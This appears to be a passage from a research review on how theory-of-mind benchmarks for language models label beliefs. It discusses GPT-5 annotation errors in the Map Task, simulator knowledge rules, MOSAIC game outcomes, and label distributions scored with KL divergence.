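At the first of these moments, both people think they agree, so a single label for common ground would probably count it as success. The same approach would remove the ambiguity over blue wool in MindCraft, where A's "yes" and B's "no" can both be correct labels for different questions.

GPT-5 labelled all 13,077 mentions. The researchers compared its labels for 504 of these with one researcher's labels, and found at least one error in 28 (5.6%). But misunderstandings are rare. At the rate in the whole collection, the sample would contain only about nine, too few to tell how reliably GPT-5 detects them.

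The rate of misunderstandings depends heavily on how the labels treat landmarks that have different names on the two maps. GPT-5 first labeled 924 mentions, or 7.1%, as misunderstandings. Most of these involved two names for the same landmark, such as "old mill" and "mill wheel". Li and colleagues reasonably reclassified them as aligned, because the partners usually soon worked out that they meant the same place. That left 239 misunderstandings, or 1.8%.

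GPT-5 also received both maps, which gave it what Li and colleagues call an omniscient bias. In one conversation, the guide mistook the finish for the start, and the pair misunderstood each other for nearly half the conversation. GPT-5 missed this. The researchers think it treated the contradictions as noise, partly because, unlike the participants, it could see how the maps fitted together.

The scheme has a similar weakness when a landmark is missing from the follower's map. If the follower tries to imagine where it is, the scheme labels both participants as having the same landmark in mind, although the follower may be imagining it in the wrong place.

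### Whatever an agent saw or was told

In a simulator, a program can produce labels without anyone's judgement. It usually counts an agent as knowing whatever the agent has observed or been told, as in EnactToM. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same idea of access to information to sort questions from nine text benchmarks. Real partners depart from this rule in at least four ways.

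| | What happens | Label | What B may really think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | A told B an hour ago that the mug had moved | B knows | It is in the cupboard |
| Inattention | The mug is in view, but B is reading a recipe | B knows | It is in the cupboard |
| Distrust | A tells B, but A is often wrong | B knows | A has probably made a mistake |
| Inference | B finds the cupboard empty and sees A laying out cups on the sideboard | B doesn't know | It is on the sideboard |

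How much this matters depends on the partner. A scripted character can't forget or doubt anything unless its designer allows for it, so the rule is correct by definition. A language model may overlook a message, as when an agent in EnactToM read an error message stating a constraint and later violated it again. All four departures are common in people. A model that has learned to assume its partners know whatever it has told them could therefore score perfectly in the simulator and still frustrate a person working with it in a kitchen.

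The record must also contain the event that the label depends on. Chung and colleagues removed 50 questions (4% of those they had collected) from BigToM, a set of short stories written by a language model. The labels for these questions assumed a later event that the stories left out, so readers could not have properly worked out the answers.

### Outcomes that a theory predicts

Yan and colleagues label each kind of game in MOSAIC's treasure hunt with the outcome they would expect if Marie, who knows where the reward is, reasoned as instructed. For example, if she is competing but is told not to consider the Participant's beliefs, they expect her to head for the reward and give its location away. The treasure hunt has no labels for beliefs.

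A game can match the label without any such reasoning. A Participant who always walks to the left will reach the expected box about half the time. Yan and colleagues guard against this by scoring Marie's signals and the Participant's response separately.

Good reasoning that leads to the wrong outcome is harder to guard against. Suppose Marie tries to deceive the Participant, who sees through it and goes to the other box. The Participant has reasoned one step further than Marie, but the game counts as a failure. A game also counts as a failure if Marie is told to ignore her partner's beliefs but deceives the Participant anyway.

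None of the openly available models did significantly better than chance, so such cases probably had little effect on the published results. They would matter more with stronger models, because good players are most likely to outwit each other.

### What a perfect label would leave out

If we knew for certain that B thinks the mug is in the cupboard, we could say whether a model had correctly identified B's belief, but we still couldn't answer several questions about how good a partner the model is.

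One thing the labels cannot settle is whether the belief matters. If the guests are drinking from glasses, B will never need the mug. In the Map Task, Li and colleagues followed 1,665 series of references to a landmark and found that in 331 of them the partners never reached a shared understanding. Sometimes the partners gave up on a landmark and moved on. A model that tried to clear up every mismatch would have wasted their time.

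If the belief does matter, A still has to decide whether to tell B about the mug or fetch it. The best choice depends partly on the partner, since a forgetful person may welcome a reminder that an expert finds patronising. Riemer and colleagues want benchmarks to include partners with different personalities in different social settings, so the right action could differ even when the belief label is the same.

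Several actions may also be equally good. Chen and colleagues score a model's predicted message by how similar it is in meaning to the message the person sent. If the guide had written "go around the pyramid", a model that suggested asking "can you see the pyramid?" would score worse, although the question might prevent a mistake. This scoring method is a fair way to test whether a model can predict what somebody will write, but not whether its message would help.

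The drawing score compares the model's predicted strokes with the correct route. Squares on the route earn full credit, those one square away earn two thirds, and those two squares away earn one third. This allows for small differences, but a model that correctly predicted a follower's wrong turn would apparently lose points.

A label also can't show how a model reached its answer. A model can get most beliefs right by copying the state of the world, as the calendar tests showed. The review *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) cites a study suggesting that models may be able to solve current benchmarks without simulating anyone's mental state the way people do.

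Asking models for a reason does not settle this either. Chung and colleagues had eight models choose from every combination of the possible answers and reasons. All eight picked the right reason with a wrong answer more often than the right answer with a wrong reason. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 23.8% and 13.0%.

Their experiments with Jev, a model built to choose among fixed options, suggest that some correct answers are also fragile. On questions Jev had earlier answered correctly, it was right 96.4% of the time when it saw no reasons. When the researchers swapped the reasons, so that a wrong answer came with the reason for the right one and vice versa, accuracy fell to 25.3%. Adding irrelevant text made almost no difference, so extra length did not cause the drop.

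### Why keep labels at all?

Labels help explain why a team failed. As the comparison of predictions with regret showed, they can distinguish a partner who misjudges what B believes from one who judges it correctly but says nothing. Designers would have to fix these two faults differently.

Labels can also distinguish models with similar overall scores. In Kowalyshyn and Scheutz's study, o3-mini and Gemma had about the same number of discrepancies. But o3-mini often failed to record a change in someone's beliefs or goals, while Gemma had only one such omission listed in six dialogues and far more contradictions. A difference that large is probably real, even with unreliable judges.

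Comparisons can still be correct when many of the labels are wrong. In the example of the misreporting players, the better model still came first because the wrong labels affected both models in the same way. A comparison becomes unreliable when the errors depend on who is being scored, as they did when Claude judged people much less accurately than o3-mini judged itself.

A fixed label also lets other people find its faults. Chung and colleagues were able to remove 50 bad questions, and Li and colleagues to reclassify hundreds of misunderstandings, because they could inspect the answers.

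### More than one right answer

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, propose checking labels against people's answers. They took 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks, seven on everyday and social judgement and two on theory of mind, and collected 2,685 responses from 117 people. On average, the responses matched the official answer only 69.7% of the time. If all nine benchmarks count equally, the agreement figures they give for the other seven imply an average of about 68% for the two theory-of-mind tests. Participants rated each option from 0 to 100 instead of picking one, which may have lowered the agreement.

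Ying and colleagues recommend keeping the whole range of people's answers as the label. Suppose 70% of people think that B expects the mug in the cupboard, and 30% think that B has guessed it moved. A model that gives these options 75% and 25% has captured the disagreement better than one that gives them 95% and 5%, but both would get full marks if the majority answer were the label. One measure that Ying and colleagues suggest is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match:

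Divergence = Σ p × ln(p ÷ q), summed over the options

Here p is the share of people who choose an option, and q is the probability the model gives it. The first model has a divergence of 0.006 and the second 0.32.

A split like this can mean that some people are sure of one answer and the rest are sure of the other, or that everyone is unsure. Ying and colleagues therefore also asked people how confident they were. They warn that people may disagree because a question is badly worded, and that such disagreement is not evidence of how people understand minds.

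Collecting so many answers is expensive, and people share biases that we may not want a model to copy. Onlookers can also be wrong about what a partner in a task meant. If the guide meant the lower meadow, that remains true even if 90% of onlookers guess the upper meadow. A range of answers suits questions where the evidence leaves several possibilities open, such as what somebody is looking for. Where a partner can say what they meant, Li and colleagues' separate labels are more useful.

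### Fair human scores and tests of consequences

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz argue that researchers should compare models with people who have the same information, instead of expecting no errors. Without the video, people also lost track of what the searcher and director believed, so some of the models' errors reflect the difficulty of the task. However, these human scores are only as reliable as the judge that marked them, which was right 52% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest testing models separately as participants, as overhearers of a conversation and as analysts who see everything, because each role provides different evidence.

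Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz rank contradictions as most serious and omissions as least serious, though they give all types equal weight in their results. No fixed ranking can be right for every task. For example, failing to record that B doesn't know the pan is hot is an omission, but it is worse than a contradiction about the mug.

A more direct approach is to change what the partner knows and see whether the model's behaviour changes appropriately. Ying and colleagues recommend systematically giving or withholding information in tests generally. In the mug story, researchers could run the same scene twice, once with B watching the move and once with B out of the room. A good partner should mention the mug if B missed the move, but needn't if B saw it. The researchers would control what B could see, without having to label exactly what B believed.

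As with the MindCraft recipes, this works only if speaking carries a penalty. Otherwise, an agent could do well by announcing everything it does, without considering B.
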